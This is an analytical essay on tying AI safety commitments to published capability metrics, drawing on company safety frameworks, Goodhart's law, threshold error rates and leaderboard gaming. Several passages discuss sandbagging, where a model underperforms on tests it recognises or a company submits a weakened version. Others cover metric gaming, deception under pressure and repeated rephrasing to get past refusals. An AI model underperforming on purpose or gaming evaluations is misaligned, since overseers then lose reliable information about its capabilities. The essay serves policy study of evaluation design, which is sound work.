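# Should AI safety commitments be triggered by externally published capability metrics?

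## What it means to tie a safety commitment to a published score

An if-then commitment in AI safety is a promise to take a stated safety measure if an AI system reaches a stated level of capability. A company can make such a promise about its own models, and a government can write one into law. In both cases, someone has to determine when the condition has been met. One option is to use a published metric, which is a number that a body other than the one bound by the commitment publishes under a stated method. It could be a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), a rank on a public leaderboard, or an index that combines many benchmarks into one figure. Central banks, health agencies and bond investors have all tied commitments to published metrics, with mixed results.

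### The if-then commitment as Karnofsky described it

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a primer by Holden Karnofsky that the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2024, describes the general form of an if-then safety commitment. If a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to put them in place.

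In Karnofsky's worked example, a future model might stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons and so put them within reach of many more people. He called the capability that triggers the commitment a tripwire capability. Here it is the ability to coach a malicious person interactively until that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and "substantial" might mean more than 10 per cent.

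Once a model has that capability, the developer may deploy it only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from extracting the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. A developer that cannot meet both conditions must neither deploy nor keep the model. In practice, this probably means pausing development when warning signs appear, while the model is still some way short of the tripwire.

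Testing is the hard part, because nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would ask novices to make a real weapon, some with the model and some without. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) lists substitutes, from the realistic and expensive to the approximate and cheap: laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in pathogen, trials in which a human expert plays the future model over a chat line, and question sets on chemistry and biology. Most testing in 2024 was of the cheap kind. A model that does badly on easy questions is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may be far from it too, since answering questions is much easier than coaching an amateur through the whole process. Karnofsky therefore proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. If a model passes those, he argued, developers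 should assume a strong possibility that it has the capability, and act. He also sketched five more tripwires, covering state weapons programmes, cyber operations, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, persuasion and the automation of AI research, and looked for threats that could plausibly cause damage above $10 billion or $100 billion. He disclosed that he is married to the president of the AI developer Anthropic.

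Both papers describe the idea near its origin, and practice has changed since. Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then commitments in 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, summarise the old version as pairing capability levels with required safeguards and including a commitment to pause. In February 2026 the company moved away from pausing unilaterally and turned its map of capabilities and safeguards into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) explained that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either.

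The newest form of the idea dates from the last weeks of 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

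### Who measures, what they measure and what follows

Discussions of tying safety commitments to published scores often conflate three questions: who produces the score, what it measures, and what happens when a model crosses the threshold.

The developer usually produces the score. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers specify the dangerous capabilities in advance and conduct the assessments themselves. A developer can also invite an outside evaluator. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR examined part of an Anthropic risk report, using a draft internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. An independent publisher has no part in the commitment. For example, Epoch AI tracked the best models in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* with its own index,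 which gives each model a single general score. Companies can also share a measure and still apply it to themselves, as in Pachocki's proposal that every company use loss.

Epoch AI's index measures general capability, while Karnofsky's tripwires concern particular dangers. The index is least relevant to the tripwires for weapons and most relevant to the one for automating AI research. Karnofsky defined that tripwire partly as a dramatic acceleration over the pace of progress in 2022–2024 and suggested tracking general performance to look for it, so a general index bears on it fairly directly.

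A threshold is a stated value of a metric. It becomes a trigger if crossing it automatically sets off the promised action, as in the weapons example, where the safeguards must be in place. Crossing it may instead oblige someone to review the situation and decide what to do, which is how the US Federal Reserve treated the unemployment figure in its Evans rule of 2012. An automatic trigger needs a much more reliable metric than a duty to review does, because a misleading score can set off an expensive response without anyone reviewing it first.

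### Arguments for and against an outside number

The main argument for tying a commitment to an external score is that a company bound by the commitment is tempted to conclude that its models fall below the threshold. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy, described this temptation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged the company to pause or slow down alone, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the capabilities. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, and he may be right. But a company that writes the definition, runs the test and interprets the result can loosen any of the three in private, which it cannot do with a score that someone else computes and publishes.

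Competition is another reason to use a published score. The 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer allows for escape clauses, under which a company may stop complying if a rival outside the arrangement is close to building more capable models. To invoke such a clause honestly, the company has to compare its models with the rival's, and its private tests are a poor basis for that. A common public score at least gives everyone the same figure to discuss. The need for such a score has grown since 2024. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company faces intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the field.

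A published score also lets anyone see when a commitment has been breached. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, doubt that evaluations can guarantee safety, but they accept that results can serve as coordination points, giving governments and companies shared facts to use in deciding what to do.

These measures protect the trigger for a commitment, but a company can still change what it promised to do when the trigger is met. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter objected that nobody has committed to pausing if they "can simply change the commitment any time". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, likewise complained that the company had changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Karnofsky answers that he always expected a new kind of policy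 to change a great deal, and that rigid promises can bind a company to measures that turn out not to help safety. Journalists at Transformer had argued in 2024 for a middle course, in which companies write their own commitments and the law makes them keep them. An externally published score would make such a law easier to enforce, but it cannot replace the law.

The first objection to relying on outside scores is that they are loose proxies for capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every available measure is of something related to AI capability but clearly not identical to it. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that answers 60 per cent of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. One can predict a similar result on other questions from the same set, but not what the model will do for an attacker with a real target. A score is also only a lower bound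 on what a model can do. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of a class of software flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The 5 per cent result was accurate, but publishing it would have badly misled anyone relying on it as a safety trigger.

Publishers also have access mostly to released models. Karnofsky's example restricts how a developer may store a model, so it applies before any customer has used it. The Anthropic risk report that METR examined relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, which an outside publisher working from released products would not have. This objection is strongest where the danger arises inside the company, as with automated AI research.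 That is awkward because it is also where a general score fits best.

### Gaming, drift and delay

A published metric can fail as a trigger in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

Gaming a metric means changing the score without a matching change in what it is meant to measure. Suppose a company must lock down its weights once a model scores 80 on a public exam. It submits the model with a tight limit on thinking time, receives a 76, and sells the unrestricted version. Companies normally want high benchmark scores for marketing, but they have a reason to want low ones if a high score triggers expensive safety measures. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model might do it on its own if it recognised that it was being tested. Outsiders can trust a metric only if they know the method, but openness makes gaming easier, and test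 designers try to keep their questions off the public web so that models cannot memorise the answers.

Measurement drift is a change over time in what a given value means. Suppose a commitment sets a limit of 150 on an index, and the publisher drops two outdated tests and recalculates the scale. A model that scored 148 on Monday scores 153 on Tuesday, although the model has not changed. Auditing the company would not help, because no one has cheated. The people who wrote the limit needed a rule for handling revisions to the index.

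Delay is the time between a model gaining a capability and the published score reflecting it, plus the time the response takes. Suppose a model reaches the dangerous level in March, goes on sale in June, and receives its score in July. If the safeguard then takes until October to build, the danger goes unaddressed for seven months. Anthropic encountered a version of this problem with its biology studies, including a long laboratory trial, because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

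### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about using a statistic in this way came out of British monetary policy. In the late 1960s the economist Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England, where he worked on an equation for the demand for money, meaning how much money people and firms will hold at given incomes and interest rates. The equation looked stable. Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?* that the Bank used this stability as one argument for abolishing its direct limits on bank lending, since it meant the Bank could control the money supply through interest rates alone. The Bank published the new system in 1971.

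Within a couple of years the equation for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, had broken down. Interest rates reached 13 per cent in autumn 1973, yet broad money had grown far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. The Bank's own 1974 study, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, traced the excess to changes in how banks behaved after the reform. Free to compete, they bid so hard for large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. This increased broad money, but part of the increase no longer meant what it used to.

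Goodhart noticed that equations of this kind were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst failures were almost always in the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. He turned this into a joking footnote for a 1975 conference in Australia. As quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), the law states that an observed pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The paper adds that the law covers several distinct failures. The British episode supports this, since re-depositing borrowed money resembles gaming, while the wider change in how banks competed is closer to drift.

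Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, describes a purer case of gaming. One proposed method of control relied on the share of liquid assets that banks held. These assets included commercial bills, a form of private short-term borrowing, and banks could create more of them by making bills cheaper for customers than ordinary loans.

Researchers may find that an AI benchmark score closely tracks a dangerous ability, but they will have found this while the score had no serious consequences. The correlation may not survive a rule that makes the score a reason to stop selling a product. Goodhart's law describes only a tendency, though, and Goodhart himself called it a quip. Narrow money, which the Bank of England had not made its main indicator, continued to behave much as predicted. That is some reason to keep a second measure that has no consequences attached.

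### False alarms and missed alarms

Even an honest, stable and promptly published score contains noise. Epoch AI put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99 on its index, with a confidence interval from 151.54 to 158.38. A limit at 155 would have fallen inside that range, so no one could have been sure whether the model was above or below it.

Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at a true level of 100, and the published score equals the true level plus a normally distributed random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. Twenty harmless models have a true level of 98, and two dangerous ones have a true level of 102. If a published score of 100 or more triggers an alarm, a harmless model triggers it only when its error is at least +2 points, or one standard deviation, which happens 15.9 per cent of the time.

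| Threshold | Chance that a harmless model sets off the alarm | Chance that a dangerous model escapes it | Expected false alarms (of 20) | Expected missed alarms (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 50% | 2.3% | 10 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 102 | 2.3% | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Karnofsky recommended a buffer, acting when tests suggest that the tripwire is near, which here means choosing a lower row number and accepting more false alarms. Going from 100 to 98 adds about 6.8 false alarms and prevents about 0.27 missed ones, so it is worthwhile only if a missed alarm does at least 25 times as much harm as a false one. That is easy to justify if the alarm starts a two-week review and the danger is a biological weapon, but a company will dispute every point of the threshold if the alarm starts a six-month halt.

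Better measurement reduces both errors. With a standard deviation of 1, the threshold of 100 produces each error only 2.3 per cent of the time. Gaming undoes this improvement because it shifts the score in one direction, which repeated testing does not average out. If a developer lowers a dangerous model's score by 3 points, with the original noise, the model's chance of scoring below 100 rises from 15.9 to 69 per cent.

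## Company safety policies that used public benchmark scores

Few AI developers have written a public benchmark into a safety commitment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025. It names two policies that rely on benchmark numbers far more than most, one from the coding start-up Magic and one from Elon Musk's company xAI. The others mainly describe dangerous capabilities in words and leave the company to judge whether a model has them. Even using a public test does not guarantee an externally published score. Outsiders can read the questions and the scoring rule, but the company usually produces the score by running the test on its own model before release.

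### Magic's 50 per cent rule

Magic published its AGI Readiness Policy in 2024, when it was still behind the leading developers. The policy covered cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and keep themselves running, and potentially assistance with biological weapons. Magic promised to develop detailed tests for these dangers before it deployed a frontier coding model, and it used LiveCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems, to set the deadline for that work. If its models were found to "exceed a threshold of 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench" at the end of a training run, Magic would add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to the policy before substantial further development and before releasing such models. If adequate tests were not ready by then, it would halt development until they were.

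A model that solves half of a set of programming problems may be no help to someone attacking a power grid. Magic's own example of a dangerous cyber capability was far more demanding: a model that made it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. The 50 per cent score was in effect a deadline for building better tests. A loose proxy is good enough for that, because a false alarm only makes the company do some work it had already promised to do. The more serious consequence, the halt, applies only if the company has not prepared.

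The deadline was close from the start. A rival's model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 48.8 per cent on LiveCodeBench problems from April to June 2024, according to the reference scores in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for smaller developers. The dates matter because LiveCodeBench adds problems over time, and one batch may be harder than another. Claude's score was only 1.2 points below the 50 per cent threshold, so the threshold could not represent frontier performance for long.

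The fixed score was still useful after the frontier advanced. Magic had also promised to test any model that exceeded "the current frontier of coding performance" before releasing it. A company one year behind the leaders in 2026 could build a model far beyond anything that existed in 2024 without exceeding that frontier, but the model would still exceed the fixed score.

In December 2025 METR still listed Magic's policy with the 50 per cent clause. Magic still promised to publish its full set of safeguards "by the time we complete our policy implementation", so on paper the work that the trigger was meant to force was still to be done. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), published in September, reported a training method more than ten times as efficient as those behind the leading open-weight models. The company was aiming for superhuman coding agents and automated AI research,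 which its own policy treats as a danger. It measured its progress by pretraining loss, partly on private code from other start-ups.

A weakness of this design is that outsiders could not test the model when the trigger applied, at the end of a training run, because only Magic had it. Anyone could have run LiveCodeBench on a model that Magic had released, but Magic should have finished the promised work by then.

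### METR's screening template and policies like it

METR's template closes part of this gap. A developer that adopts it publishes its benchmark scores with every model release, and every three to six months it gives an outside auditor its scores and its forecasts of when it will reach the thresholds.

The template offers a cheap set of measures to developers well behind the frontier. To qualify, a model must score below a stated mark on every test in two lists. The first list covers general ability in answering questions, mathematics and programming, with marks somewhat below the best results of early 2024. The second covers particular dangers, with marks well below both human experts and leading models. METR left the marks themselves blank for each developer to fill in, but gave reference scores to guide the choice:

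| Test for a particular danger | Subject | Human experts | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Laboratory protocols | 79% | o1-preview 73.1%, GPT-4o 57.4% |
| BioLP-Bench | Biological laboratory protocols | 38.4% | o1 33%, GPT-4o 20% |
| eyeballvul | Finding flaws in software | – | Claude 3 Opus 14.1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming, as a sign of ability in AI research | – | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

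The developer must also not have trained the model specially on chemical or biological data, because a specialised model could be dangerous even if its general knowledge were mediocre.

If a model fails any of these conditions, the developer must test it much more thoroughly. The developer tries to show that the model cannot do certain tasks even after a serious effort to make it succeed, and an outside organisation reviews the findings. The developer repeats this process every six months and for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods). If the developer cannot confirm within four weeks of starting that its security matches the model's capabilities, it halts frontier development.

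The requirement to score low on every test makes a dangerous model less likely to go undetected. In the worked example at the end of the last section, a dangerous model had a 15.9 per cent chance of scoring below the threshold on a single test. With three such tests and independent errors, its chance of scoring below the threshold on all three is 0.159³, or about 0.4 per cent. The requirement also causes more false alarms. A harmless model, which had a 15.9 per cent chance of crossing the threshold on one test, has about a 40 per cent chance of crossing it on at least one of three. This rate is tolerable only because an alarm just starts another round of tests.

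If a rule let a developer release any model scoring below 60 on a biology exam, no later test would catch a misleadingly low score. The score may be low because the testers prompted the model badly, because the model underperformed on purpose or because the exam missed the dangerous skill. METR's template carries some of the same risk, since it lets a developer whose model scores low skip the costly tests. It limits that risk by setting the thresholds far below the dangerous level and requiring the developer to test again before each deployment. The 0.4 per cent figure is optimistic, however, because it treats errors as independent, when poor prompting or deliberate underperformance would lower all the scores together.

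Some companies have adopted similar rules. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, starts with public and in-house benchmarks. If its model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that evaluators found was definitely below a danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. This saves a smaller company a lot of money, but the presumption is only as reliable as the evaluation of the other model. If someone later finds better tools or prompts for that model, as researchers did for GPT-4 Turbo, the evaluation no longer supports G42's conclusion.

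Microsoft also screens its models in two stages. It runs a "leading indicator assessment" during the main phase of training, after that phase and again before deployment. It repeats the assessment at least every six months for models that the framework covers. Microsoft uses the result only to decide whether a model needs deeper inspection. In that second stage, it rates each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical, using thresholds that it deliberately keeps qualitative for flexibility. An indicator score alone therefore cannot lead Microsoft to pause a model, and that decision depends on definitions such as "meaningful uplift" to an attacker.

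### xAI's pass marks

xAI uses test results as pass marks for release. Its Risk Management Framework sets two. On MASK, a public benchmark of honesty, a model must give dishonest answers less than one time in two. On a private set of chemistry and biology questions, which xAI built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it must answer fewer than one in twenty of the restricted ones. xAI said it planned to add limits tied to other benchmarks.

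These are the clearest numbers in any of the twelve policies, and they are easy to apply, but neither measures how capable the model is. Testers using MASK ask the model something neutrally, then put it under pressure to lie, and compare the answers. xAI treats the result as evidence about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. A model that lies under pressure 49 per cent of the time passes, which is a low standard for a serious risk. A better score would not rule out loss of control either, because a model might be honest in ordinary conversation and still resist correction when given a long task with access to computers. Google DeepMind instead looks at whether a model understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. A model without those abilities can do only limited harm, however often it lies.

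The limit on chemistry and biology questions measures refusal, so a model that knows how to make a weapon can pass by declining to explain. Refusal is useful while xAI controls access to the model, but METR points out that such safeguards work only as long as the developer keeps the weights secure, and that users may later find prompts that get around them. A low average answer rate is also less reassuring if users can try repeatedly. If each attempt at a restricted question had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, someone who rephrased it twenty times would get an answer with a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. In reality the attempts are not independent, and the model might always answer one harmless question in twenty and refuse the others, which would give the same average.

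Seven of the twelve companies in METR's comparison committed to drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing, for example by giving it good tools or removing its tendency to refuse. Magic and xAI, the two companies that relied most on scores, did not make this commitment, even though a score can understate a model's capabilities without this work.

The companies' incentives also differ. Magic had a reason to want a low LiveCodeBench score, since a high one brought obligations. xAI wants good MASK scores for both safety and marketing, so the danger is that it trains its models to do well on the test without making them more honest elsewhere, rather than that it sandbags.

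### In-house tests and vague thresholds

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic rely mainly on their own evaluations and judgement. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice trying to create a known threat. It reaches DeepMind's threshold if it helps attackers with low to medium resources in a way that adds expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic's 2025 policy referred to a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Competent evaluators could disagree about whether the same test results show that a model has reached any of these thresholds. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision.

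In-house testing has advantages over public benchmarks. OpenAI can test a model before release and use questions that would be dangerous to publish. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the most powerful settings and the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. However, outsiders have to trust the company to report the results accurately.

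*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) found that companies had set their thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification, and often relied on proprietary tests, so third parties could hardly verify whether a model had crossed one. OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks and DeepMind's cyber threshold describe roughly the same harm, but OpenAI's is based on what the model can do and DeepMind's on how much extra harm would result, so a model could cross the first and not the second. Neither DeepMind nor Anthropic had an equivalent to OpenAI's higher "Critical" level, and Anthropic had no cyber threshold at all.

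Current rules do little to make companies use a common measure. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 both let developers choose their own thresholds. The code asks companies to define measurable risk tiers in terms of what models can do, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

Anterola and colleagues propose to translate the companies' language into expected harm. For each route of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected harm rises to $45 million, and the model accounts for the additional $25 million.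 The calculation then adjusts for release conditions, since a model that only vetted customers can use should do less damage than one that anyone can download.

In this calculation, a benchmark score is evidence about one of the inputs, usually the chance of success. The calculation also shows why a narrow benchmark can miss the risk. Many attacks have several steps that must each succeed. If an attack has four steps and each works half the time, the whole attack succeeds 6.25 per cent of the time. If each step works 60 per cent of the time, that rises to almost 13 per cent. A modest gain on a test of one skill can therefore accompany a doubling of the danger if the model improves at the other steps too.

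The inputs are still too uncertain to support an automatic trigger. The paper puts the worldwide harm from cybercrime without AI at $500 billion a year, based on an estimate whose 90 per cent confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Its attack volumes, success rates and adjustments for release are the authors' own illustrative values. For biological weapons, the authors concluded that the evidence was too thin to set any common minimum, so nobody yet has a defensible way to choose a published score that would trigger safeguards against them.

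### What Anthropic changed in version 3

Anthropic responded to uncertain thresholds by reducing what they automatically triggered. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company promises only to "strive to advance" the measures it recommends to the whole industry. Williams and Freund note that some of these were unilateral commitments in the old policy.

Some conditional promises survived, but they require different things at each threshold. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic still commits, whatever its competitors do, to at least its existing third-level protections, which include automatic filters on the model's conversations, access controls and security measures. At the threshold for high-stakes sabotage, it promises to describe its models' capabilities and its monitoring. At the threshold for automated AI research, it promises to pursue the relevant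 goals in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap. The weapons promise is an if-then commitment in Karnofsky's original sense, with a definite safeguard attached. The others mainly oblige the company to publish information or keep working towards its goals.

Anthropic made the change partly because capability tests were ambiguous and partly because, according to an unofficial summary of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a single company might be unable to provide the higher levels of protection. The research organisation RAND had found that securing model weights robustly against state-level attackers was "currently not possible" and would need help from the national security community. Under the old policy, a model that crossed a high enough threshold would have required safeguards that nobody could build, so Anthropic would have had to pause alone or rewrite its promise. A public benchmark could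 have shown more quickly and definitely whether a model had crossed the threshold, but the required safeguards would still have been unattainable.

Anthropic offers more disclosure instead of automatic consequences. *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports external review* describes reports every three to six months on capabilities, threats and safeguards, with outside experts reviewing them under certain conditions. The reports give outsiders more to criticise, but readers have to weigh a long argument rather than check a single score.

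Anthropic has also revised the new policy often, listing four further versions by 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Frequent revision may well improve a policy on a fast-moving technology, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to a particular commitment. If a threshold were defined by a number that someone else publishes, any change to it would at least be easy to notice.

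Anthropic's handling of cyber risk shows an advantage and a drawback of relying on a company's judgement. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 policy put off setting a cyber threshold and version 3.0 dropped the category, though the company continued testing for it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported on 30 November that the company was holding back its newest model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the delay could be extended "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January. A rigid list of thresholds with no entry for hacking would not have required this delay. But no outsider can determine whether Anthropic is satisfied, and the company could equally have decided not to wait.

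### When a rival's release loosens the rules

The triggers described so far add obligations when a company's own model becomes more capable. Several policies also have conditions that can reduce obligations based on what another company does. Anterola and colleagues observe that OpenAI assesses "marginal risk", the risk its model adds given how other developers behave. If a rival has already released something just as dangerous, OpenAI's model adds less risk.

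DeepMind recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, but it may accept a lower level if it judges that adequate, for example because other developers apply the same level to similar models. Meta's critical threshold concerns a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, which a model no longer does once a competitor sells one that can do the same. Amazon compares the help a model gives attackers with the help available from other public research and tools, so each dangerous release elsewhere raises the baseline. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors", and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps it.

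There is a reasonable case for such conditions. If anyone can already download a model that gives the same dangerous advice, one careful company's restrictions protect few people and may send customers to a less careful competitor. But the conditions can also lead companies to weaken their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose company A weakens its safeguards because company B has released a comparable model. B can then cite A's weaker safeguards to justify relaxing its own, and a third company can cite both. Anterola and colleagues warn that when one company adopts weaker triggers, others find it harder to stay strict.

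A fixed baseline prevents a rival's release from moving a model back under a threshold. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021, and DeepMind's measures it against a world without generative AI. A rival's release in 2026 changes neither baseline, although it may still affect what safeguards the company then considers adequate.

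A published score could help to establish whether a rival's model is comparable in capability, but not whether it has similar safeguards. Errors are also more dangerous when scores are used to justify lowering safeguards. If a rival's score is too high because its model has memorised the test, a company may remove protections in response to a threat that does not exist. A single benchmark may be enough to start another round of testing, but a company that wants to lower its safeguards should have to show that the rival's model matches its own on several measures, that attackers can get hold of it, and that it lacks the protections the company proposes to drop.

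## How leaderboard and benchmark scores have been gamed and worn out

Developers have competed over public scores for years, even though the scores triggered no safety commitments, and the competition has already distorted some of the best-known ones. The most popular leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, ranks chatbots by users' votes. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, remarked that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores. Almost every developer has so far wanted high scores, but many of the techniques for raising a score would work just as well for keeping it below a safety threshold.

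### How LMArena turns votes into a rating

The leaderboard began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company, LMArena, which now calls itself Arena. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. A simple win rate would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. LMArena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a positive strength π_i and assumes that it beats model j with probability

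P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

The site finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale like the one used for chess players. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 per cent of the time, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51 per cent. Two models can be compared without a direct match because both have results against shared opponents.

Doubling every model's strength leaves all the win probabilities unchanged, so the votes determine only the gaps between models, and the publisher has to choose the zero point. Meta's Llama 4 launch text, which Willison reproduced, gave an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick a score of 1417. The same version scores 1067 in an example in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's introduction to its rating software, because the example fits a separate batch of votes with its own zero point. A safety limit of 1,400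 Arena points would therefore mean little unless it also named a reference model and its score.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site. The team found that LMArena let developers test unreleased versions under anonymous labels and publish only the one they preferred. By its count, Google tested 10 such versions between January and March 2025, and Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, tested 27.

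Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest rating tends to go to a version that was lucky with its voters. If the random error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten identical copies scores about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. Real versions also differ in quality, which increases the gain from choosing among them but makes part of that gain genuine.

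The paper gives inconsistent estimates of the effect, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Both figures come from simulations, which depend heavily on the assumed variation between versions. The live tests are more informative. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

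In its reply, Arena said that the paper's simulation used an arbitrary variance. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this fell to zero as new users voted on the released model. It added that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. Arena is right that the identical copies prove little about its accuracy, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. But a developer that can choose between two equally uncertain scores will publish the higher one, 1069. New votes eventually remove the luck, so a commitment based on this leaderboard would have to wait for them.

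Developers can also train their models on what the site's visitors like. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate against a fixed rival on 500 Arena questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent. Arena objected that an AI judge, not human visitors, had scored the answers. That limits how far the result applies to the live leaderboard, but the win rate still doubled without any gain in general knowledge.

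The mix of questions also changes, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9 to 43.5 per cent between April 2023 and January 2025. A model that the site has retired isn't tested on the new questions, but its old results still affect other models' ratings. In a simulation of four models, retiring one halfway through such a shift completely changed the final ranking.

Arena has since tightened its rules, but it still allows private testing. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a developer may test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version before the test ends. If the developer later releases one of them, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer could therefore know for weeks that its model was over a safety commitment's threshold before the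 public saw any score.

### The Llama 4 that users could not download

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its Maverick model quickly took second place on the leaderboard, as The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported. The ranked version was different from the one Meta released. Meta's launch text called the ranked version an "experimental chat version", but most people who saw the ranking would have assumed they could download the model that earned it.

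The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version of Llama 4 gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. It dropped from second to fifth when LMArena applied a statistical correction for style, and the released version ranked 32nd. In a statement that Willison quoted, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental model was customised to please human voters. Meta's head of generative AI denied training the models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

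Under a safety threshold, a company could do the opposite, submitting a weaker version for rating and selling a more capable one. Arena now removes a model it tested before release if the released version differs. The two versions of Maverick ranked 30 places apart, which shows how much a model's rank can depend on the version tested. A safety commitment would therefore need the same rule and someone to check that companies follow it.

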